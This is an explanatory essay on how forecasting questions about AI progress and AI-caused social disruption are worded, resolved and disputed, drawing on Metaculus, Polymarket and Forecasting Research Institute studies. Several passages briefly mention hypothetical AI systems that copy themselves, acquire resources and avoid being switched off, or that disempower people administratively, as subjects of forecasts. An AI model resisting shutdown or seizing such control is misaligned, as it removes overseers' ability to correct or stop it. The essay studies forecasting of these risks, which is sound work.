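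| Conversation | A Turing test, in which judges try to tell the AI from a person, of the type used for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and with judges who set out to expose the AI |
| Knowledge or common sense | At least 90% on puzzles that require knowledge of the world | At least 75% in every subject of a broad exam called MMLU, and 90% on average |
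| Academic or technical skill | The 75th percentile on the SAT's mathematics section, from images of the pages | At least 90% on interview-level programming problems |
| Action | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a model car at 1:8 scale |

AI reached the SAT standard years ago, so that test no longer separates one modern system from another. The Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots, last took place in 2019. The question can still be resolved because it requires only a test of that type, but somebody now has to organize one. The 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* still exists, but a company that sells coding assistants has little reason to find out whether the same model can explore it.

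A system could therefore meet the definition without anybody proving it. In late October 2026, when both questions were still open, Metaculus gave a median date of September 2027 for weakly general AI. But a quarter of the probability in the combined forecast fell before September 23, 2026, which had already passed. Some forecasters may not have updated their forecasts. Others may believe that a qualifying system already exists but that nobody has run all four tests on it.

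People could also disagree about the conversation test's pass mark. Under one set of rules for adversarial Turing tests, an AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. With five human participants, the AI passes if half of the judges each rate at least one of those people as less human than the AI. Someone who hears that an AI "passed the Turing test" may imagine a stricter standard.

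Passing all four tests wouldn't convince everyone either. A few traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put a 76% chance on the criteria being met by a system that the market's creator wouldn't feel comfortable calling AGI. Very little play money is behind that estimate, and it depends on one person's feelings about a system that doesn't exist yet. Still, it shows that although each test was meant to make the definition harder to dispute, people could still disagree about whether a system that passed them all was AGI.

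The median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* has since moved about seven months earlier, to April 2030. If AI can already do the academic parts of the criteria, that date depends heavily on when robots can build model cars and when somebody holds a two-hour Turing test.

### When money depends on one word

Vitor complained about Alexander's conduct but still conceded the bet, because both of them cared about more than the $100 at stake. Strangers betting large sums have less reason to concede.

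In June 2026, Polymarket had a $345 million market on a peace deal between the United States and Iran, and the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. The two governments announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. One side could argue that the agreement counted as permanent because it ended the fighting without setting a date for it to resume, and no new peace is more permanent than that. The other could argue that an interim agreement is by definition not permanent.

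The word "permanent" could describe either what the agreement promised or what would happen afterwards. A resolver could check the promise by reading the text, but could not confirm a permanent outcome by any deadline, because war might break out again the following year. A question writer could have avoided this ambiguity by asking whether both governments would sign a document that describes the end of hostilities as permanent, or whether neither would strike the other for twelve months.

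Polymarket sends such disputes to the holders of a cryptocurrency token, who vote on the answer. Nine holders controlled half of the voting power, and because voters are anonymous, traders couldn't tell whether the people deciding the result also had money on it. A voter with a million "Yes" contracts, each paying a dollar if the answer is "Yes", would gain a million dollars from that ruling, whatever they thought "permanent" meant. By contrast, PYMNTS doesn't let its employees trade the AI disruption contracts that settle on its data, and Alexander and Vitor chose a judge whose identity they knew.

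Voters without a stake may have another reason to misreport their view. A token system normally rewards people for voting with the majority. In this it resembles the reciprocal scoring experiments, where forecasters earned money by predicting one another's answers. A voter who privately thinks the agreement falls short of a permanent peace, but expects the largest token holders to vote that it qualifies, does better by voting with them.

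In another Polymarket case from 2026, traders bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, would sell any within a set period. The ruling was "No", but a sale within that period was disclosed afterwards. The ruling was wrong if the question was about what Strategy did, but right if it was about what the public knew when the market closed. Only the written rules could determine which question the traders had been answering. A rule that lets a market wait for late disclosures also delays payment to the winners.

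Two cases can't show that money causes disputes, especially since both drew attention because they went wrong. Larger markets also have more people looking for flaws. But money does change how people read the rules. The creator of the Manifold market offered to pay the losing side double if a later test proved that side right, which is easy with play money and much harder with $345 million.

### How often questions break

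The annulment rate is a rough measure of how often questions fail completely. According to Bosse and colleagues, Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. They estimate that about 4% of the questions their own system wrote needed annulment. That estimate is based on three bad questions in a sample of 100, with a plausible range of 1.1% to 8.4%, so the machine-written questions may have been no better than Metaculus's.

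All three questions failed because of missing data. A government shutdown ruined one, and the permitted sources for the other two had never published the figure each question needed. Experienced forecasters expected somewhat more problems in a separate set of 149 questions from the same system, rejecting 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise unlikely to resolve.

These rates probably understate the risk for questions about social disruption. The machine-written questions all had to resolve within about three months, while Gates's forecast covers twenty years. A data source with a 2% chance of disappearing in any year has about a 33% chance of disappearing within twenty years (1 − 0.98²⁰). The rates also leave out questions whose answers people disputed. Metaculus resolved its question about Alexander's bet, so no count of annulments includes it, despite the anger at Chen's verdict.

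### Which failures would hit disruption questions hardest

The cases above failed, or nearly failed, for five main reasons, and each has a likely counterpart in forecasts of upheaval.

| Cause | Where it appeared | How it could affect a forecast of disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined adjective | "Permanent" peace with Iran | "Profound" instability, "significant" job losses |
| Lost or unhelpful source | The Loebner Prize; Polymarket's two mathematics prizes | An agency stops publishing a series or changes its job titles |
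| Letter against intent | Robots in place of people; gold scores outside the named prizes | Offshoring halves the number of customer service jobs |
| Date of event against date of disclosure | Strategy's bitcoin sale | A company admits years later that AI replaced its trainees |
| Judges with a stake | Anonymous token holders | Historians or economists whose own jobs are at risk |

An undefined adjective would probably do the most to make a forecast of disruption impossible to resolve. When Alexander and his critics disagreed about what counted as a farmer, they could look at the same picture, show it to people who didn't know the prompt, and run the test again on a better model. GPT-4o's pictures made the answer obvious. The years from 2026 to 2046 can't be rerun, so if half of the judges think they were profoundly unstable and half don't, no second test can settle the disagreement.

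Even some capability questions contain a vague word. LEAP asks about AI solving, or "substantially assisting" with, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In November 2026, mathematicians gained an AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. An AI would clearly qualify if it found the central argument, but not if it only corrected the references. For cases in between, a resolver can at least check who contributed each step of the proof. A resolver can't do the same for "AI substantially contributed to the unrest of the 2030s", because unrest has no comparable list of steps.

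Replacing an adjective such as "permanent" with a number shifts disputes from the word's meaning to the gap between the question's wording and its intent. That gap is easier to manage because people can spot it by reading the rules, whereas an argument over "permanent" can surprise even a trader who has read every line. Polymarket's traders could have known before betting that only two prizes counted, just as a forecaster can see that a jobs question doesn't take the cause into account. People who read the rules may find such a question less relevant to what they want to know, but they won't lose money by misunderstanding it.

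Question writers usually give too little attention to late disclosure, even though economic upheaval often becomes clear only in hindsight. The committee that dates American recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. A question on whether a recession would start by mid-2008 would have resolved wrongly if it had required an answer that summer. Employment figures have the same problem on a smaller scale, since statistical agencies revise them. Writers can fix this by specifying whether the first published figure or a later revision counts, and by setting the resolution date some months or years after the period ends, though forecasters then have to wait longer for their scores.

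Judges with a stake in the outcome are the hardest problem to avoid completely. Gwern could rule on pictures of llamas without gaining or losing anything, but anyone who judges the social effects of AI in 2046 will have lived through them. A historian who lost a university post to software may find the period more turbulent than one who grew rich from AI shares. The two sides can still insist on judges whose names and financial interests are public, a safeguard Polymarket's traders didn't have.

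## How much of the forecaster's meaning a precise question keeps

A question can resolve without dispute and still settle very little. If US unemployment peaks at 6% before May 2030, the question built from Amodei's prediction will quickly resolve as no. But someone who expected AI to cause riots, or to leave a generation of graduates with nothing to do, will know little more about whether they were right.

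Karger and colleagues call this a trade-off between rigor and relevance. The questions that matter most to policymakers may take decades to resolve rigorously. Questions about early signs resolve quickly, but people can argue about whether they matter. Critics dismissed the first forecasting tournaments as "games of trivial pursuits". Karger and colleagues doubt that any single question can avoid the trade-off, and they recommend a portfolio that mixes easily resolved questions of doubtful relevance with plainly relevant ones that are hard to resolve.

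One version of the problem is mostly about waiting for a forecast to resolve. Predictions of AI disruption also lose meaning when a writer replaces "instability" with an unemployment rate, even if both have the same deadline. Researchers have found a way to measure the loss in both cases.

### Putting a number on the loss

Suppose a forecaster gives serious upheaval a 10% chance, in whatever sense she means it. A precise question has a 20% chance of resolving as yes. If it does, she will raise her probability of upheaval to 30%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 5%. (These have to average 10%, and they do: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%.)

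One measure of a forecaster's uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is the variance, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability she gives to yes. This is also the Brier score she should expect if she states her true belief.

| | Chance | Belief in upheaval | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | | 10% | 0.090 |
| If the answer is yes | 20% | 30% | 0.210 |
| If the answer is no | 80% | 5% | 0.0475 |
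| Average after the answer | | 10% | 0.080 |

The answer removes 0.010 of her original uncertainty of 0.090, or about 11%, and the other 89% remains after the question resolves. The 11% is the question's value of information as a share of the maximum possible, which is what she would gain from being told for certain whether upheaval was coming.

A question is valuable to a forecaster if one of its possible answers would change her mind and that answer is reasonably likely. News of an AI-led coup might raise her probability of societal disruption from 10% to 95%. But if she gives the coup one chance in a thousand, a question about it would remove, on average, less than 1% of the variance in her forecast.

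The Forecasting Research Institute instead uses a logarithmic formula, Kullback-Leibler divergence, which replaces the variance with the entropy, −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). In the example, entropy falls from 0.325 to an average of 0.281, so the question is worth 13.6% of the maximum instead of 11%. The institute prefers logarithms because many of its forecasters work with tiny probabilities, and it thinks a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

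The two formulas nearly agree here, but they can differ a lot when the outcome is very unlikely.

### Seventy-five questions about extinction

McCaslin and colleagues used the logarithmic measure to look for questions whose answers would change people's minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Between May 2022 and October 2023 they interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named earlier events that were at least 10% likely and would shift it substantially. The researchers turned the replies into 75 questions with exact criteria. After a quick screening, eight superforecasters and 11 experts spent longer on about a dozen of them, along with popular questions from forecasting platforms.

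The table gives the average value of some of these questions, as a share of the maximum.

| Question | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| "Administrative disempowerment" by AI | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
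| Nobody has built a general AI that passes tests of both ability and safety | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| An AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet (from a platform) | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| Failing institutions | 2050 | 0.26% | 0.25% |

Among questions due by 2030, administrative disempowerment ranked first in both groups. Its lead among the superforecasters depended on one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. For that person the question was worth 25% of the maximum. The other seven averaged about half a percent, which would have ranked the question much lower. The 25% also depends on the formula, and would have been about 5% if the researchers had used the variance.

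With so few people, none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. But on average, the interview questions due by 2030 were nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the most popular AI questions on forecasting platforms (*p* = 0.025). So the most popular questions aren't necessarily the ones that would change people's minds about the larger issue.

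The "failing institutions" question is the closest of these to what people usually mean by social disruption. It would resolve as yes if charitable giving collapsed in the United States, corruption rose dramatically there or in Europe, or autocracy spread dramatically around the world. It scored low because the participants were forecasting extinction, and government corruption was of little help in predicting that. Someone forecasting political turmoil would presumably value the question far more, so a question writer who copies the ranking also adopts extinction as the thing to forecast.

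Colleagues who knew the experts' views helped choose the questions, but their choices poorly predicted what the experts valued. For example, a question drawn at random from the rejected half, about AI buying more than $1 million of goods and services a year on its own, came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

### What "administrative disempowerment" turned into

The phrase suggests machines taking over the government. The full criteria are on Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, and any one of them is enough for a yes:

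- In one country, AI systems keep at least 1% of people from all or a good part of their money for a year, or block domestic assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP for that long.
- In a liberal democracy, they prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.
- They restrict the movement of more than 3% of a country's residents for three months.
- They cut more than 10% of a population off from the internet, or from legal parts of it, for three months.
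- They legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for a year.

The question's writers set the thresholds carefully, noting for comparison that about 2.5% of voting-age Americans can't vote because of a felony conviction and that 81,000 people were on the US No Fly List in 2016. But a commenter on Manifold thought the criteria were far from what most people would understand by the phrase. To the commenter, it sounded more like an AI seizing a national government through blackmail or force.

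The commenter has a point. If a country used AI age checks to keep children off social media, and more than a tenth of its people were under the age limit, that could arguably meet the internet condition, though few parents would call it disempowerment. But an AI system that wrongly removed 4% of voters from the rolls, and so decided a close election, wouldn't count.

Such shifts seem to be common. McCaslin and colleagues rated how much the ideas from their interviews differed from questions already on forecasting platforms, then rated the finished questions on the same scale. The two ratings matched only about 40% of the time. Some ideas became more distinctive when they were turned into questions, and about as many became less so. One interviewee had proposed the arrival of "advanced, planning, strategically-aware AI", as the researcher Joe Carlsmith defines it. The finished question asks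 whether Carlsmith will say by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident such an AI exists. This version is much easier to resolve, but a forecaster now has to consider how cautious Carlsmith is.

The team also changed some questions deliberately. If an event is almost certain or almost impossible, learning whether it happened provides little information, so the writers adjusted thresholds or dropped conditions to bring the probability closer to 50%. This made the questions more informative in theory, but it could move them further from the event the expert had described.

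### Two camps that stayed apart

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to find questions that would bring two opposed groups closer together. In April and May 2023, the researchers recruited 11 experts who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The groups disagreed about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The two groups read each other's arguments, debated online and in video calls, and proposed questions that might settle some of the disagreement by 2030.

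The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to governments and the public taking the risk more seriously, not to their opponents' arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the groups, because each side could summarize the other's case well.

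Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the proposed questions by how much two people would still expect to disagree after learning each answer. In their example of a nearly perfect question, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about how likely the growth is, so learning the answer in 2030 would end their disagreement about the risk.

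The real participants found nothing like that. One of their best questions was whether METR, or a similar group, will conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would, in expectation, shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

The group medians help explain why the effect is so small. The sceptics thought a yes had only a 1% chance. A yes would raise their probability of catastrophe tenfold, but only to 1%, while the worried group would be at 25%. A no would bring the worried group down to about 23%. The two groups would remain more than 20 percentage points apart either way.

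Six questions had no value for the median member of either group. They included three that a question writer looking for signs of disruption might well have started with: whether US economic growth will average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, whether Democrats and Republicans will come to differ sharply over how high a priority AI should be, and whether the government will require tests of AI systems before release.

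Of the questions due by 2030, the sceptics would learn most from whether superforecasters had become more worried, and the worried group would learn most from whether prominent safety researchers had become less worried. Both questions have exact criteria, but they measure opinions, much as a panel vote does.

### Poor questions or a distant disagreement

The participants may have written weak questions, and there is good evidence that some were weak. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems with very different goals will all tend to seek resources and resist being shut down. The METR question touches on this and did comparatively well. Another version, whether at least four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate the tendency by 2030, was worthless to the median participant in each group. One participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce. Another objected that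 the answer depended so heavily on the judge that any forecast was "essentially meaningless".

Exact criteria can also fail because people imagine different events when a question resolves yes. If "Will an AI resist being shut down?" resolved yes, a worried forecaster might picture a machine defying a government, while a sceptic might picture a minor laboratory result that meets the criteria on a technicality. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest this as one reason why learning the answers would change people's views so little.

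The other explanation is that the two camps disagree mainly about what happens long after 2030. Both thought AI would very likely outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic, 88% for the median worried participant). The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI will displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance to a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI, not far from the worried group's 40%. Events by 2030 are unlikely to show which group is right about when AI will displace humans.

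Probability theory also limits how much forecasters can expect to raise a low probability. To be consistent, someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Forecasters who give low probabilities will therefore look stubborn on almost any set of short-term questions.

Two questions about economic growth partly tested the two explanations, though Rosenberg and colleagues didn't design them to. The question about 4% growth by 2030 had no value for the median worried participant. The question about growth above 15% in a single year before 2070 scored 8.9% of the maximum, the highest of any question for that group, but only 0.02% for the sceptics. It has both a higher threshold and 40 more years, so the comparison can't show which difference raised the score. People who accepted the growth figure could also disagree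 about whether it was a reason for more or less worry. One worried participant would have become somewhat less worried after such a year, reasoning that very powerful AI had evidently arrived and humanity had survived.

Distance in time probably explains more of the gap than bad writing does. McCaslin and colleagues' questions were worth nine times as much as the platforms', but those for 2030 were still worth an average of only 1.2% to the superforecasters. This isn't independent confirmation, because the same eight superforecasters had taken part in the debate with the worried group. The institute adds that when two people disagree a lot, a single question that could bring them together is unlikely to exist, because they would already disagree less if it did. The Alice and Bob example shows that such a question is logically possible, but the institute's claim fits what 22 people found after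 two months of looking.

Several answers together can change forecasts more than a single answer can. McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters about every combination of answers to four high-scoring questions. By then, the forecasters' average probability of extinction had risen to 0.94% because two of them had become more worried. If all four questions resolved in the alarming direction, that average would be 10.7 times as high, at about 10%. If none did, it would fall to about 0.3%.

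Later results haven't shown which camp is right. The debate grew out of the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, in which superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030. An AI did so in 2025. On the 38 short-term tournament questions that the institute checked, superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, and both underestimated AI progress. Most of the questions from the 2023 debate don't resolve until 2030, so nobody knows yet whether the participants will change their minds as much as they predicted.

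This is partly encouraging for predictions of disruption. Amodei's deadline falls in 2030 or early 2031, so a question due in 2030 doesn't have to stand in for events in 2100. Its wording may still lose some of his meaning, but the question's writer can improve that. Gates's forecast runs to 2046, so a question due in 2030 would lose meaning through both its wording and the gap in time.

### The same event in different words

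Surveys of AI researchers give reason for caution about treating a stated probability as a fair record of what somebody believes, as the calculations above do. In the 2023 survey already mentioned, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defines full automation as the point when machines could do every occupation. The 774 respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anybody adopted it, and to ignore work such as jury service where being human is an advantage in itself.

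An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The forecast date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but it was 69 years later. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 also found gaps of more than sixty years. The researchers don't know why. They asked when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers before asking about all occupations, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have considered adoption despite the instructions.

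People with the same view of the technology might give very different dates depending on whether the question writer chooses "AI can do everything a paralegal does" or "AI can replace paralegals."

The format in which people enter a number can matter even more. As part of the 2022 tournament, published in 2023, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of small risks, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

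The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so either could have caused the drop. Someone who means "possible but very unlikely" may answer 2% when asked for a percentage and one in many millions after reading about lightning. Both can express the same feeling, and neither looks much like a considered probability. The test didn't include experts or superforecasters, whose answers would probably change less because they have more practice with such numbers.

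Different versions of a question don't always produce different answers. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of a question about extinction or similarly bad outcomes, according to its *FAQ*. In 2023, the median answer to each version was 5% or 10%. This suggests that changes such as adding "within a hundred years" may not affect answers much, but it is weaker evidence about changing from percentages to odds.

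Wording can also affect who answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the survey and declined to take part. He thought many of its questions assumed the outlook of people who fear that AI will destroy humanity. If enough people with his view do the same, the median will rise even if nobody changes their mind. A survey that asks only how much upheaval AI will bring could lose its least worried respondents in the same way.

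### One claim written four ways

Imagine a columnist who writes in January 2027 that AI will make the United States unstable by the end of 2030. An editor asks her what she means. She says serious public disorder, with AI as a main cause, even if it acts indirectly. Here is her claim in each of the four forms:

- An exact question: will the official unemployment rate reach 10% in any month from January 2027 to December 2030?
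- An index of five equally weighted questions over the same period. Will unemployment reach 8%? Will unemployment among new graduates reach 10%? Will riots in some year be at least double the number in 2026? Will the federal government send troops to stop unrest in three or more states at once? Will a million workers go on strike in one year? A final score above zero, which takes three yeses, counts as instability.
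- A panel: in January 2031, will most of five named historians agree that AI made the country unstable?
- A forecast without a resolution: two teams estimate the probability of her claim as she wrote it, and each earns money for predicting the other's median.

The table is purely illustrative. The outcomes and their probabilities are invented, and bold type marks a verdict that differs from the columnist's own.

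| Imagined outcome | Chance | Columnist | Exact question | Index | Historians | Two teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI spreads and life stays calm | 70% | No | No | No (−100) | No | No verdict |
| AI layoffs lead to riots and strikes | 4% | Yes | Yes | Yes (100) | Yes | No verdict |
| AI causes mass layoffs, but generous benefits prevent unrest | 6% | No | **Yes** | No (−20) | No | No verdict |
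| Fear of AI brings riots and strikes at full employment | 6% | Yes | **No** | Yes (20) | Yes | No verdict |
| A banking crash unrelated to AI brings unemployment and riots | 10% | No | **Yes** | **Yes** (20) | No | No verdict |
| Rushed repairs of software flaws that AI found stop card payments, and looting follows | 4% | Yes | **No** | **No** (−20) | Split | No verdict |

The exact question matches the columnist's verdict in two of the six cases, and the index matches it in four. Counting cases is misleading, though, because the calm outcome has a 70% chance, and every method that gives a verdict agrees with her there. Instability, as she means it, has a 14% chance, so someone who always said "no" would match her 86% of the time. The share of variance removed is a better test. The next table also includes the index's question about riots on its own, and treats the split panel as a coin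 toss.

| Version | Chance of matching the columnist | Share of variance removed |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering no | 86% | 0% |
| Unemployment reaches 10% | 74% | 0.7% |
| Index above zero | 86% | 27% |
| Riots double | 90% | 52% |
| Historians | 98% | 84% |

The unemployment question is nearly useless for judging whether the columnist was right. If it resolves as yes, the probability that she was right rises from 14% to 20%, and if it resolves as no, it falls to 12.5%. The index is far more informative. The riot question alone is more informative still, because the columnist was talking about disorder and two of the index's five questions are about jobs. Combining questions is safer for a question writer who doesn't know what the forecaster meant, but one who has asked the forecaster can sometimes do better with a single question.

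If the forecaster had meant mass job losses caused by AI, the unemployment question would remove 44% of the variance and the riot question less than 2%. We can't tell whether a statistic is a good proxy for "instability" until we know which kind the forecaster has in mind.

The historians' 84% is a high estimate, because the table assumes that they read "unstable" as the forecaster does. If they took it to mean mass job losses caused by AI, they would vote yes in the second and third outcomes and no in the others, and their verdict would remove only 6% of the variance. A panel can keep more of her meaning than any statistic can, but it can also lose nearly all of it if it misreads the word. The historians' instructions should include her explanation to the editor, and practice cases would show whether the historians had understood it.

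The two teams each give a probability in January 2027, four years before the historians meet. They never give a verdict, so they remove nothing afterwards. Even if both teams accepted every probability in the table, one could report 14% because it takes "unstable" to mean disorder, and the other 10% because it takes the word to mean job losses. That gap might look like a disagreement about AI when the teams disagreed only about what "unstable" means.

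Both the index and the riot question would wrongly count the banking crash, because neither includes a condition about cause. A rule about AI's role could exclude the crash, but it would be hard to write. If it were strict enough to exclude the crash, it could easily exclude the looting after the failed repairs too.

The columnist could look at a table like this before the criteria are fixed. If she objects to a verdict, the writer can still change the question without being unfair to anyone. If she can't say which verdict she would want for mass layoffs without unrest, she hasn't yet decided what she is predicting, and changing the question's format won't solve that.
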